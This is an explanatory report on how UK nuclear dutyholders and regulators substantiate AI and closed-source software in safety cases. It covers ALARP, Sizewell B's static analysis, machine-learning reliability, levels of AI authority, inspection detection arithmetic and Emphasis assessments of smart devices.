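# Substantiating AI software in nuclear systems when its code and learned behaviour are hard to inspect

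## What a nuclear safety case asks of software

In the nuclear industry, substantiation means showing, with enough evidence, that a system is fit for its purpose. Nuclear sites have long had to substantiate pumps, relays and pressure vessels. They later had to substantiate computer programs, and now they must do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). In *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency lists uses such as monitoring the condition of equipment, diagnosing faults and automating the non-destructive examination of components. It warns that moving AI from research into working plants is not straightforward.

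AI software is hard to substantiate because suppliers may withhold their code and because a trained model's behaviour does not follow from any line of code that a person wrote. The United Kingdom's established way of justifying conventional software in nuclear plants depends heavily on people being able to read the code and trace its behaviour back to what its designers intended.

### The case and its legal tests

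The dutyholder is the organisation legally responsible for a nuclear site or activity, usually the licensed operator. It must set out in a safety case why the activity is acceptably safe. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group set up by the government's nuclear safety advisers, quotes an official description of the safety case as "a living dossier which underpins every safety-related decision made by the licensee". The core of a safety case is an analysis of the hazards and faults that could hurt someone, on or off the site, and a demonstration that the plant's equipment and procedures keep such events rare enough. Safety cases often present this as claims, arguments that support the claims, and evidence that supports the arguments. When a safety case also covers malicious acts and harm to the environment,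 it becomes a safety, security and environmental case.

The dutyholder writes the safety case and the regulators assess it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates nuclear safety and civil nuclear security. In England, the Environment Agency regulates radioactive waste and discharges. Neither body tells the dutyholder how to design the plant. UK law mostly sets goals and leaves the dutyholder to show that it has met them. This allows for new technology, but it also allows disagreement about how much proof is enough.

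The main safety goal is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the UK government treats the two phrases as interchangeable in *Ways of Working* (2025). The dutyholder weighs the risk that a measure would remove against the time, trouble and cost of the measure. Littlewood and colleagues describe three bands of risk. In the highest band, the risk is intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances. In the middle band, the dutyholder must keep reducing the risk until the time, trouble and cost of going further are out of proportion to the gain, and near the top of this band the disproportion must be gross. In the lowest band, the risk is broadly acceptable and no detailed working is necessary.

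BAT, "best available techniques", is the environmental counterpart of ALARP. The Environment Agency must use its powers to keep the public's exposure to radiation from waste disposal as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors, and operators use BAT to achieve this. According to the UK government, only the risks and sacrifices of the dutyholder's own business count towards compliance with ALARP, whereas a judgement on BAT can include wider socio-economic and environmental factors. A computer that protects a reactor and also limits a discharge may have to satisfy both the safety and the environmental regulator.

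ALARP is hard to apply to software because the comparison needs some estimate of how much safer a measure would make the plant. Littlewood and colleagues found this estimate very hard to make for most programming techniques. A tighter coding standard or an extra review probably removes some faults, but nobody can say how much it lowers the chance of an accident. Dutyholders therefore rely on relevant good practice, which means following the standards that industry and regulators already accept and justifying any departure from them. This works tolerably well where good practice is settled.

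Alongside these legal tests, ONR applies the engineering principle of defence in depth. It expects several independent barriers between a fault and its consequences, so that no single failure leads to harm. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR's guide for its inspectors, applies this principle to software. Where the most important safety functions need more than one kind of safety system and one of them is a computer, another should work without a computer. ONR also expects the dutyholder to justify using a computer at all, because complexity makes adequate safety harder to demonstrate.

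### Why software faults are systematic

Bearings wear and relay contacts corrode, so they eventually fail, possibly in conditions in which they worked perfectly the day before. Software doesn't wear out, but it can contain what engineers call systematic faults, which are introduced in the original design or a later change and stay hidden until particular input values and timings trigger them. The program will then fail every time those inputs and timings recur, until somebody removes the fault.

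As a result, several familiar remedies are less effective. Replacing the computer but running the same program does not remove a mistake in that program. Running four copies side by side protects against a broken circuit board, but all four contain the same mistake and can fail together.

A program that works for one input may fail for a nearby one, whereas a physical beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Testing every possible input is not feasible. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a system that reads 50 sensors, each on a 100-point scale. It has 100<sup>50</sup> possible inputs, and testing them all at one per second would take about 10<sup>92</sup> years. It is also uncertain which conditions need testing. The Ariane 5 rocket failed because it reused software from Ariane 4 that had not been designed for Ariane 5's launch conditions.

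The same authors point out that the word "systematic" can mislead if it suggests that probability does not apply. Nobody knows which inputs a protection system will receive next or which of them would expose a fault, so failures in operation are still uncertain events. A safety case can therefore give software a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system does not act when required, and set that figure beside the figures for valves and pumps, but the software figure is hard to justify.

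### Production excellence and independent confidence building

UK regulators ask for two separate bodies of evidence, which they call legs. ONR expects both wherever a safety case depends on a computer-based system failing less often than about three times in ten demands, so in practice they apply to almost any system with a serious safety role. More important functions need more evidence in each leg.

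Production excellence is evidence that the makers specified, built and tested the system to a high standard. It includes a modern quality management system, a test programme that checks every function, and design practice that follows the accepted standards for safety software. People who took no part in the specification or design must validate the complete system before it goes to site. After installation, people who did not help specify, design or make the system must devise a further demonstration that it works with the plant.

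Independent confidence building starts after the suppliers have finished the software. A team independent of the suppliers checks it, preferably with methods that differ from theirs. The team reviews how the suppliers designed and produced the system and whether their tests covered what they should have. It also carries out what ONR calls a "searching analysis" of the product, which normally includes static analysis, the examination of a program's text without running it.

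The legs affect each other. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the dutyholder must correct them, review the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. Extra strength in one leg can reduce what is required of the other, but ONR wants both to be sound.

Both are wanted because they supply different kinds of evidence. Evidence about a production process is indirect. Good practice ought to leave fewer faults, but how many fewer, and how much safer the plant is as a result, is a matter of judgement. Analysis and testing of the finished product give direct evidence about the software that will run. Littlewood and colleagues would usually prefer direct evidence to indirect, and proof that a type of failure cannot occur to statistics showing that it is rare, though they admit that every such ranking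 has counter-examples.

### What access to the code allowed at Sizewell B

The UK's best-known trial of this approach was at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast. Its designers used a computer-based primary protection system to shut the reactor down in an emergency. Four redundant channels monitored the plant and voted, and any two could trigger an action. A second system with no computer in it provided defence in depth. Michael Spicer, answering for the government in a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1989), said the computer would protect against all faults and the secondary system against the "less unlikely" ones.

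The software was large for its purpose. Littlewood and colleagues put it at 100,000 lines of code and about as much configuration data, compared with about 10,000 lines in an average modern novel. Most of the code was written in PL/M-86, under coding standards meant to keep it readable. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the government told Parliament in October 1991 that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, would not consent to the software's operation until Nuclear Electric, the operator, had made an acceptable case. The inspectorate wanted excellence of production, independent design assessment and comprehensive testing.

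Nuclear Electric's independent assessment took effort comparable to the developer's own. A large part of it was static analysis, which Ward (1993) describes in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*. The analysis was retrospective in that the analysts worked on software others had already written. Their tool, MALPAS, translates source code into a simpler language, then traces the paths the program can take and how each piece of data affects others. At its most demanding, it compares what a routine computes with a mathematical statement of what it should compute, which reveals a discrepancy whether or not any test would have triggered it. Static analysis tools of that period could handle only part of a programming language, and Littlewood and colleagues warn that translation was slow and could introduce errors.

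Static analysis examined the source code, but the reactor's computers ran binary instructions that a compiler had produced from it and engineers had stored in memory chips known as PROMs. The compiler was itself a complex program, and a fault in it could have put an error into the chips that reading the source would not reveal. *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents* (Pavey and Winsborrow, 1993) described a highly automated technique for showing that the contents of the chips matched the source. The analysts' findings about the source could then count as evidence about the installed system.

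The primary protection system at Sizewell B also underwent dynamic testing, which means running the system and watching what it does. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, described tests on a representative set of the equipment, using a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. Each test took about five minutes. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give the number of simulated demands as 5,000, which would take about 17 days of continuous running at that rate.

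In 1991 the inspectorate judged that the lowest probability of failure on demand that anyone could justify for software like Sizewell B's was about 1 in 10,000, and only if the software fully met a demanding set of conditions. The plant's overall safety case required only 1 failure in 1,000 demands, and those who assessed it, including the regulator, agreed that the evidence supported this figure. The figure covers failures to shut the reactor down and keep it safe afterwards, but not needless shutdowns.

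Some specialists thought that tests on a statistically representative mix of demands would have given greater confidence in the same figure. Bishop and Povyakalo describe the 5,000 demands as reliability testing in support of the claim, but Littlewood and colleagues, writing much closer to the event, treat the point as unresolved and could find no agreed principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary. Full access to a system does not settle everything. Nuclear Electric had the source code, the chips, a cooperative supplier and years to work in, but it ended up with a modest figure and a disagreement about how much confidence to place in it.

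The strands of evidence also had different requirements. A team can run simulated demands without reading the code, as long as it has a copy of the equipment and a way to feed it signals. The static analysis and the comparison with the chips required the source code. Access to code still matters in the same way. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) reported that the engineering firm Atkins would use MALPAS to check the reactor protection software for Hinkley Point C, which must happen before any fuel goes into the reactors.

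### How a model learns, and what runs it

The British safety consultancy Adelard expects most AI that reaches nuclear sites in the near future to be machine learning, in which a computer derives its behaviour from data (*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, a 2026 study for ONR). The most common starting point is supervised learning. If a site wants a model to score photographs of waste drums between 0 and 1 for corrosion, people first collect thousands of photographs and label each with the right answer, 1 for a corroded drum and 0 for a sound one.

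The model is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input is the brightness of each pixel. The formula multiplies these values by parameters, adds up the results and passes the sums through simple curves, repeating the process layer after layer until it produces a single score. A model may have from thousands to billions of parameters.

Training is the search for good values. Write the model as f(x; θ), where x is a photograph and θ stands for all the parameters together. For N photographs with labels y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>N</sub>, the average error is

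L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ( f(x<sub>i</sub>; θ), y<sub>i</sub> ),

where ℓ measures how far a score lies from its label. The training program usually begins with random parameters, so the first scores are worthless. It then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers it:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> − η ∂L/∂θ,

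with η setting the size of the step. After many thousands of such steps the scores mostly agree with the labels. Developers watch progress on a set of validation photographs and finally measure performance on test photographs that played no part in the training. If they then freeze the parameters, the result is a static model. A model that goes on learning in service may change its behaviour at any time, and Adelard thinks that showing every possible change to be safe would be infeasible in most cases.

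Training sets the corrosion model's parameters together to reduce the error on the training photographs, so no engineer chooses any particular value. In conventional software, by contrast, a configuration value, such as the temperature at which a reactor must shut down, has a reason that one person can write down and another can check. Adelard describes the training data as the real specification of such a model, because the written requirement ("find corroded drums") is too loose to determine what the model should do with every possible photograph.

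The AI component of a system therefore has two parts, a file of parameters and an ordinary program that loads them, carries out the multiplications and additions, and passes on the score. With a different file, the same program could look for cracks in welds. The established methods still apply to the program because it is conventional software. Static analysis can prove, for instance, that certain kinds of run-time error will not crash it. But even a perfect program will compute a wrong score if the parameters lead to one. Adelard finds that independent checking of the trained model often amounts to black-box testing, which means supplying inputs and looking at outputs.

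### Withheld code and obscure behaviour

An AI product can thus be hard to inspect for two reasons. The first is commercial. A supplier has source code, design records and test results but will not share them, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Nuclear sites had this problem long before AI, with bought-in devices such as sensors that contain small computers. ONR notes that static analysis requires access to code and that dutyholders will need their supply chain's cooperation to get it. Because the information exists, a contract, an escrow arrangement or an independent assessor bound to secrecy may provide access to it. Once the code of a conventional device is available, a team can examine it much as the analysts examined Sizewell B's.

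Learned behaviour can be hard to understand even with full access to the system. A dutyholder might train the corrosion model itself and own all its code, parameters and photographs, yet still be unable to say which drums the model will get wrong. A static model running on ordinary hardware will normally repeat a mistake on an identical photograph, so in principle its failures are systematic, like those of any other program. Adelard observes that, in practice, the inputs that cause these failures are so hard to describe in advance that it makes more sense to treat the failures as random. Mistakes are also harder to correct in a learned model. A programmer can often repair a conventional fault with a local change and then check the parts that depend on it, whereas retraining a model shifts its behaviour across all inputs, including those it used to get right.

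AI makes both parts of the UK approach harder to apply. Production excellence relies on catching the mistakes of each development stage in the next, which requires a visible path from requirement to design to code, and training breaks that path. Independent confidence building relies on a thorough analysis of the product, but there is no accepted way to tell from a file of parameters what requirement it implements. Dutyholders also cannot rely as easily on relevant good practice, because good practice in AI development is still changing quickly.

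Views on what this implies have changed. In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues advised against using neural networks, which include most modern models, in high-integrity systems. In ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), Adelard judged the regulator's safety principles strong as they stood but found that the supporting guidance needed to be reinterpreted for AI. Its 2026 study focuses on the system around the model, and on applications where that system can tolerate the model's mistakes.

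A commercial AI product may well combine the withheld code of a closed conventional device with the hard-to-understand behaviour of a model trained in-house. Negotiating access lets a dutyholder apply static analysis to the program that runs the model and examine the training records, which may reveal gaps in the data. Access does not show how the model will behave on untried inputs, so the safety case needs other evidence for that.

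## Deciding what the AI will do and what must be shown

How much of that other evidence a dutyholder needs depends on the job it gives the AI. A model that misses one corroded drum in twenty may be a useful aid to an inspector but a poor replacement for one. The dutyholder therefore has to decide early what the AI is for and how much authority it will have, and work out what could happen when it fails and whether a conventional method would do the job as well.

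UK regulators and nuclear operators have practised these decisions in two regulatory sandboxes, workshops for discussing a proposed technology before anyone seeks permission to use it. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* covers the first, held in 2023, on structural inspection and a robotic glovebox. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers a later one on weld radiographs and radioactive waste. Neither report is a formal regulatory position.

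### The function and the alternatives

The 2023 trial began with a proposal to use AI and plant data to support claims about structural integrity, the ability of vessels, pipes and other structures to carry their loads without failing. Participants found this too broad, so they moved the hardest part, predicting how long a component would last in service, to a separate workshop. They settled on the narrower task of helping inspectors find defects before a component fails.

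A description of the function also has to cover the people who work with the AI. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) suggest stating which tasks the AI will take over, which will stay with people, how the two will interact, and whether people will be able to intervene. When a machine takes over a task, somebody usually has to monitor the machine, and the description should include that new task too.

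The dutyholder then compares AI with conventional ways of performing the function, as ALARP and BAT require. ONR prefers simplicity, so it asks why a computer is needed at all. The same preference applies to AI, which the three regulators think may needlessly complicate a straightforward system.

Adelard points out that if engineers could specify the correct output for every input, they could probably write a conventional program to produce it. AI is therefore most attractive where the requirement is hardest to write down, which is also where the safety case is hardest to make. Where a conventional system can already do the job reliably, the dutyholder may struggle to show that replacing it with AI is ALARP, even if the AI is faster or more accurate. Keeping the conventional system as a backup makes the argument easier.

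Some existing standards still apply to a system that uses AI. The three regulators give the example of an AI aid for reactor operators in a control room. No standard covers it specifically, but there are standards for control rooms, for safety software and for classifying systems by importance. The regulators would expect the dutyholder to apply these, identify where the AI falls outside them, and find another way to manage the risk in each gap.

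### How much authority the AI has

Adelard proposes four levels of authority. At the lowest level, *information*, the AI retrieves documents or summarises plant data and leaves the interpretation to an operator. At the *advice* level, it suggests an action or draws attention to something unusual, such as a person on a security camera, and an operator must actively accept any suggestion. With *limited control*, it can act without permission within a narrow scope, for example by moving one valve or changing a setting up to a fixed limit. An operator can veto its actions. With *full autonomy*, it plans and carries out sequences of actions across several connected systems, probably with little oversight.

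Each level brings different failures. An information tool can give a wrong figure, which an operator may catch by checking another instrument, or it can leave out something important, which is much harder to notice. Advice is harder to check than information because the operator has to judge the reasons behind it. Limited control has one advantage for the safety case because, when the only output is a valve position, analysts can list the ways it can be wrong, such as too far open or too far closed, even if they cannot predict when. Nobody can list every sequence of actions a fully autonomous system might take, so a monitor may be able to react only after the plant has entered an unsafe state. Adelard recommends developing assurance methods for the levels up to limited control before attempting full autonomy. It expects fully autonomous AI to be used, for now, only where it has no safety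 significance or where physical limits contain it, as with a robot in an enclosed space.

The three regulators use "autonomy" to mean responding to situations that nobody programmed for or anticipated. A conventional reactor protection system shuts the reactor down without human approval, but it is automated rather than autonomous because it follows rules that engineers fixed in advance.

The AI may have more authority in practice than on paper. Adelard asks whether operators will have the time, experience and knowledge to spot wrong information, particularly since a site may have bought the AI to increase throughput or to employ less skilled staff. If operators routinely accept advice they have no time to check, the AI is in effect making the decisions, and the safety case should treat it as the decision-maker.

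### Autonomy against consequence

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC combine authority with the consequence of failure in a four-box model:

| | People decide, with help from the AI | The AI decides, with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | People can check an output before acting on it, but an error they miss could be serious. Example: AI that helps to design or maintain a safety system. | People may not have time to check. Either the AI must work properly or more robust equipment must limit the effects of its failure. Example: control and protection algorithms optimised by AI. |
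| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | The dutyholder may have more flexibility in deploying the AI. | The dutyholder must maintain the model and control changes to it, because people have less time to respond to faults. |

The two high-consequence boxes differ in whether people have time to verify the AI's output. A person might be technically able to do so in either, but when the AI is controlling a plant, the check may take longer than the time available. Where people do have time, the regulators still want a robust verification process. They also warn that one flawed AI system used at several reactors could cause the same failure at all of them.

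An application can also look less consequential than it is. The regulators describe an AI system that analyses maintenance records for a power station's turbine and identifies work that the operator could cut. If less maintenance leads to more unplanned turbine shutdowns, each may also shut down the reactor and place another demand on its protection system. A dutyholder that considered only the turbine, which is not a reactor safety system, would miss this and might place the application in the bottom row.

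The model is a rough guide to how much scrutiny to expect and does not quantify risk. It leaves out factors that ONR and the Environment Agency consider separately, such as the complexity of the application and whether the AI keeps learning in service. ONR used the model to set the direction of the later trial, which aimed to move gradually from the bottom left-hand box towards the centre.

### What the case must establish

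For the 2023 trial Adelard wrote a mock assurance case, an outline of the argument that a real dutyholder would have to complete. Its top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. No test can establish this directly, so the case substitutes a claim that people can check: the system meets a set of requirements. The substitution is valid only if meeting the requirements is enough to make the system acceptable. Adelard then divided "meets the requirements" by time, which leaves three claims to support:

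- The safety, security and environmental requirements are sufficiently defined.
- The system meets them initially.
- The system will meet them in the future.

The claim about requirements is especially important because a missing requirement undermines the case however good the rest of the evidence is. Suppose the turbine operator required its AI to find maintenance the operator could cut without damaging the turbine, but wrote nothing about reactor shutdowns. The system could meet that requirement for years while increasing the demands on reactor protection. ONR adds that incomplete requirements leave a risk assessment without a clear reference point, which makes it difficult to decide what counts as a failure.

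Requirements for the AI component also need different wording from those for conventional software. A requirement that "the model shall detect all defects" is useless because every model will miss some. Adelard recommends specifying the range of inputs and how well the model must perform on them, a standard that may vary with the type of error. An inspection model might have to find large defects more reliably than small ones, and the dutyholder might accept more false alarms to get fewer misses.

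The claim that requirements are met initially covers the whole system, including its AI. Participants in the 2023 trial doubted that anyone could substantiate the reliability of the AI component alone, so they proposed judging success by what the whole system delivers. A system containing a model with mediocre accuracy could therefore be acceptable if its other parts make up for the model's errors.

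Future performance needs a separate claim because a frozen model's surroundings still change, as cameras and motors age and lighting varies. ONR and the Environment Agency also include changes in the organisation itself, such as a growing willingness to tolerate certain defects, which could make the model's original standard for an acceptable component out of date.

The later trial used the same three claims for both of its applications. These claims would fit a conventional pump equally well. That generality helps a dutyholder place AI within an existing safety case, but it does not establish how much evidence is enough.

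### Three ways to justify an AI that will sometimes fail

Adelard assumes that an AI component will sometimes be wrong and offers three alternative claims a dutyholder can make about the consequences. Different hazards in the same system may need different claims.

**The system can tolerate the failure.** Here the dutyholder claims that no output from the AI can lead to a hazard. This may be because the system has no safety role, the AI is independent of the safety functions, or every possible output is safe. To support the claim, analysts must know the full range of outputs and everything that uses them. They can overlook a route to harm. For example, an AI that analyses plant logs may have no connection to the safety equipment, but an operator who reads its diagnosis may act on it. Two control settings may also each be safe over their whole range but dangerous in some combination.

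To satisfy ALARP, the dutyholder must show both that the AI is harmless and that it does its job well enough to be preferable to the alternatives. Adelard observes that if every permitted output is safe, a random number generator would be just as safe as the AI. But using a random number generator to control a process would be hard to defend if a conventional controller would keep the plant further from its limits.

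**Other parts of the system prevent the hazard.** The AI could cause harm, but equipment or people will detect the problem and intervene. The safety case must show that they will recognise the problem early enough and can then bring the system to a safe state. This claim fails if the AI produces a plausible wrong answer that nobody questions, or if an operator has to take over with too little time to understand what is happening. Conventional equipment usually cannot tell whether the AI's answer is correct, because if it could, the AI would probably not be needed. But it can often check something simpler, such as whether a temperature is within a safe range.

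A very high failure rate may be acceptable when an AI is used to look for answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, an AI searching for a better component design might produce hundreds of poor ones, but engineers could still use it safely if they could reliably identify the good one through conventional analysis.

**The AI removes larger risks than it adds.** This claim covers hazards that the system can neither tolerate nor reliably prevent. For example, an AI-controlled machine might occasionally damage equipment but spare workers a regular dose of radiation. If R is the present risk, B the risk that the AI removes and H the risk that it adds, the new risk is R − B + H. The dutyholder has to show that B is greater than H, that the new risk is tolerable, and that no other reasonably practicable option would reduce it further.

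H is the difficult term to estimate because AI failures are hard to predict. ONR notes that there is often little real-world data for comparing AI with the alternatives. The estimate must also include the work of recovering from a failure. If workers have to enter a contaminated area to free a stuck robot, the recovery could be more dangerous than the task the robot took over. Benefits can also be overstated. Replacing one large vehicle with several small autonomous ones makes any single crash less serious, but Adelard warns that identical vehicles may share a fault and fail together.

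### Structural inspection at three levels of authority

The 2023 inspection example shows how the burden of proof grows with the AI's authority. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, currently have about a 90% probability of detecting a defect. Their reports go to a panel, along with the results of automatic inspections, and the panel decides what to do. ONR and Environment Agency describe three ways of adding AI to this process:

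| Role of the AI | Who decides | Effect if the AI overlooks a defect | What the dutyholder must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The panel, using the AI's output with other evidence | The normal inspection may still find it | The advice is useful and does not lead the panel to cut inspections without good reason |
| Supervisor | The AI, although people can review its decisions | Nobody may inspect the affected part | The AI rarely rules out a defective part, and reviews catch enough of its mistakes |
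| Unreviewed decision-maker | The AI, using continuous monitoring | No later human check remains in the decision process | The AI and its sensors are reliable enough on their own, or another barrier limits the harm |

Suppose a plant has 100 defects and inspectors would find about 90 of them. An AI adviser that only adds places to the existing inspection plan should not reduce that number, and it may help find some of the other ten. Its mistakes would mostly waste time, as long as the inspectors remain as thorough as before.

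As a supervisor, the AI can cancel inspections. Suppose it wrongly rules out a fraction *m* of the defective parts, and the inspectors still find 90% of the defects in the parts that remain. The overall probability of detection is then

D = 0.9 × (1 − *m*).

If *m* is 5%, detection falls to 85.5%. The inspectors could use the time they save to examine the remaining parts more carefully, but they would have to find almost 95% of the defects there to restore overall detection to 90%. If *m* is more than 10%, overall detection stays below 90% even if they inspect the remaining parts perfectly. The dutyholder therefore needs good evidence about *m*, which would be largely unnecessary in a safety case for an AI adviser. It must also inspect a sample of the parts that the AI rules out, because otherwise nobody will discover the AI's mistakes.

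Finding fewer defects would not automatically rule out the supervisor. Participants thought that the existing inspection strategy might be too cautious in places, and that cancelling some inspections could still be ALARP if it freed inspectors for more valuable work or spared them an unnecessary dose. Their argument is that AI removes larger risks than it adds, and its strength depends on which defects the AI misses. Missing a few harmless surface marks might be acceptable if inspectors received a lower dose, but missing a crack in an important vessel would not be.

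When the AI makes unreviewed decisions from continuous monitoring, the inspectors' 90% no longer contributes anything. The dutyholder has to establish the detection rate of the model and sensors together, for every kind of defect that matters, and show that this rate will last. If routine inspections stop, there will be no new independent findings from them to compare with the AI's decisions, which makes evidence harder to collect when the safety case depends on it most.

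The importance of the component limits how far up this scale a dutyholder can reasonably go. Participants thought machine learning could inform automated processes for structures of low safety significance. For more significant structures, it might help optimise safety margins if the dutyholder treated the uncertainty conservatively. ONR considered it difficult to use machine learning as the primary argument for the most significant structures, although it could still offer insights into the data. Participants expected human experts to keep making the high-significance decisions at first, and suggested one panel member could represent the AI system's output.

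### Deploying in phases

A dutyholder does not have to decide the AI's final level of authority at the start. Participants in the 2023 trial favoured introducing the inspection AI as an adviser and making it a supervisor later, while gaining experience on systems with no safety, security or environmental significance. During the early phases, the dutyholder could run the AI in parallel with a different model or a fixed benchmark and investigate any disagreements. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since both could miss the same defect.

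ONR recommends a similar approach to the controls around the AI. When the AI's reliability is very uncertain, the dutyholder should generally begin with strict controls and relax them only where operating experience shows that they are stricter than necessary. This affects the original design, because a waste-sorting plant with a fixed layout may have no room to add a check if the AI performs worse than expected, and no practical way to remove one if it performs better.

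Experience from one phase does not automatically justify the next. ONR and the Environment Agency advise dutyholders to assume that existing training data is inadequate when a model moves to a new phase of operation, unless they can show otherwise. An adviser's record may come from inspection reports that people prepared, whereas a continuous monitoring system would receive raw sensor data. The record also includes the panel's corrections, so a year without a serious mistake may be evidence that the AI and the panel work well together, but it is little evidence of how the AI would perform alone. To support moving the AI to the supervisor role, the dutyholder would need to record what the AI recommended before the panel intervened and compare this with what inspectors later found.

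## Getting evidence when the code and training records are closed

Once a dutyholder has decided what the AI will do, it needs evidence that a particular product can do it. The dutyholder can produce some of this evidence by testing, but much of the rest is in other people's files. An assessor with unlimited access would want at least the following:

| Evidence | What an assessor could learn from it | Who usually holds it | Why it may be unavailable |
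|---|---|---|---|
| Source code of the program that runs the model | Whether the program could crash, corrupt data or respond too late | The supplier | Competitors could copy it |
| Compiler and software libraries | Whether tools or borrowed code could introduce faults | Other companies and open-source projects | The supplier may not have the code, or a record of which versions it used |
| Model parameters | Exactly which model is in use, and how it performs when the assessor runs it independently | The supplier, or anyone if the supplier has published them | Anyone who has them can run the model without paying |
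| Training and test data | Whether the data match conditions on the site, and whether the supplier's tests were fair | The supplier, its data vendors and earlier customers | Licences, privacy and other customers' secrets |
| Training settings, such as the step size and when training stopped | Whether the supplier controlled the training and could repeat it | The supplier's engineers | They are commercially valuable, or nobody kept them |
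| Fault history | How the product has failed elsewhere | The supplier and its customers | It could harm sales, and customers may not have noticed or reported failures |

A confidentiality agreement can give an assessor access to secret records, such as a training log, but some records were never kept.

### Four ways to obtain a model

How much a dutyholder can see depends on how it obtains the model. If it trains its corrosion model in-house, it can keep every photograph, label and setting. But it also becomes the manufacturer, so it must produce evidence of production excellence itself and find people outside the project to check the result. It will probably still depend on compilers and libraries that others wrote.

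If the dutyholder buys a finished product, the supplier keeps most of the records, but the dutyholder can often install a fixed copy on site. It can then test that copy for as long as it likes, knowing that it is testing the same model it will use.

Many developers fine-tune a model that another company has trained, perhaps on millions of general photographs, by training it further on a smaller set of their own. A dutyholder that does this has full records of only the later training, although both stages shape the model's behaviour. If it tests the model with public photographs that were also in the original training set, the results will look better than they should, and the dutyholder may have no way of finding out.

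A cloud service offers the least access. The dutyholder sends photographs to the supplier's computers and receives scores, without ever having a copy of the model. If the supplier changes the model, the dutyholder's earlier test results no longer apply to the version it is using. ONR also advises avoiding connections between plant networks and external services where practicable. A cloud service may be suitable for summarising documents, but it could hardly support a significant safety claim unless the supplier committed to a fixed version.

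### How the UK assesses smart devices

Nuclear operators have experience with closed software from buying smart devices, such as sensors and valve controllers that contain a microprocessor. Users can adjust a few settings but cannot change what the device does. Analogue replacements are becoming hard to find, and most manufacturers design their digital products for larger industries such as oil and gas. In *Safe Use of Smart Devices in Systems Important to Safety* (2023), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports that suppliers are usually reluctant to reveal designs that were expensive to develop.

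The UK method uses IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems in all industries. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and higher levels require more rigorous development. *Emphasis Class 1 and Class 2 Assessment* (Saopraseuth, Wienhold and colleagues, 2019) describes how these levels usually correspond to nuclear safety classes. SIL 1 supports Class 3, the least demanding, with a probability of failure on demand of at most 1 in 10. SIL 2 supports Class 2, with a probability of at most 1 in 100, and SIL 3 supports Class 1, with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

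An operator first specifies what the device must do, how quickly and accurately, in what environment and at which class. It then needs a manufacturer willing to complete Emphasis, a questionnaire that UK nuclear operators developed together. Emphasis has about 300 questions on quality management, the device as a whole, its hardware and its software. For example, the manufacturer must state whether it analysed the effects of design changes and whether it kept all its software under version control. It must support its answers with evidence.

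Assessors then visit the manufacturer, typically for four or five days, to examine documents and question the engineers. They judge whether each answer is adequate or leaves a gap. Other evidence may make up for a small gap. In ONR's example, staff CVs and qualifications make up for the lack of a formal staff development programme. More serious gaps require compensating work. According to Saopraseuth and colleagues, a manufacturer that cannot show that its tests cover the requirements must trace each requirement to a test and justify any requirement it did not test directly. If the design documents are missing but the source code is available, the operator can use static analysis to work out what the code does and compare that with what it should do.

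The questionnaire, visit and compensating work mainly address production excellence. ONR gives an example of how the measures for independent confidence building might increase with the safety class. For Class 3, they include tests of the device, data on previous use and an analysis of how the hardware can fail. Class 2 adds static and dynamic analysis of the source code. Class 1 adds statistical testing and an independent review of the software tools. There is no agreed set of measures, so the operator has to justify its choice for each device and application.

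One documented case is Adelard's assessment of two Rosemount instruments made by the US company Emerson. The companies first agreed how Adelard would see commercially sensitive material. Emerson then answered the assessment questions over a few weeks and supplied more than 150 archived documents for each product. Adelard visited for seven days and asked for further clarification afterwards. Saopraseuth and colleagues report that the 3051 pressure transmitter was the first smart device in the UK to complete a full Emphasis assessment at SIL 3. When the paper appeared, UK operators were still verifying that result, and Adelard had not finished assessing the other instrument, a temperature transmitter, at SIL 2.

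Staff of Emerson and Adelard wrote the paper, so it is not an independent account, and it does not cover independent confidence building. But it shows how much a cooperative supplier needs to have on file. Emerson held more than 230 peer reviews during the software architecture design phase of the 3051 project alone. An AI supplier that kept little more than the final parameters could not produce comparable evidence even if it wanted to.

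Operators have found real problems through the independent checks. At EDF Energy Nuclear Generation, which runs nuclear power stations in the UK, statistical testing revealed incorrect configurations, an unknown feature and misunderstandings about the conditions in which devices would work. Static analysis helped replace missing documentation, but when the code was poor it produced many findings, and analysts often could not tell whether a particular finding would ever cause a failure. The IAEA warns that a device that passes Emphasis can still fail in use.

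Where a manufacturer cannot support a full Emphasis assessment, UK operators have a less preferred alternative called Cogs. It requires them to support four claims:

- The documentation describes the device's behaviour adequately.
- The device behaves as documented.
- It will continue to do so.
- Its makers followed sound development and design principles.

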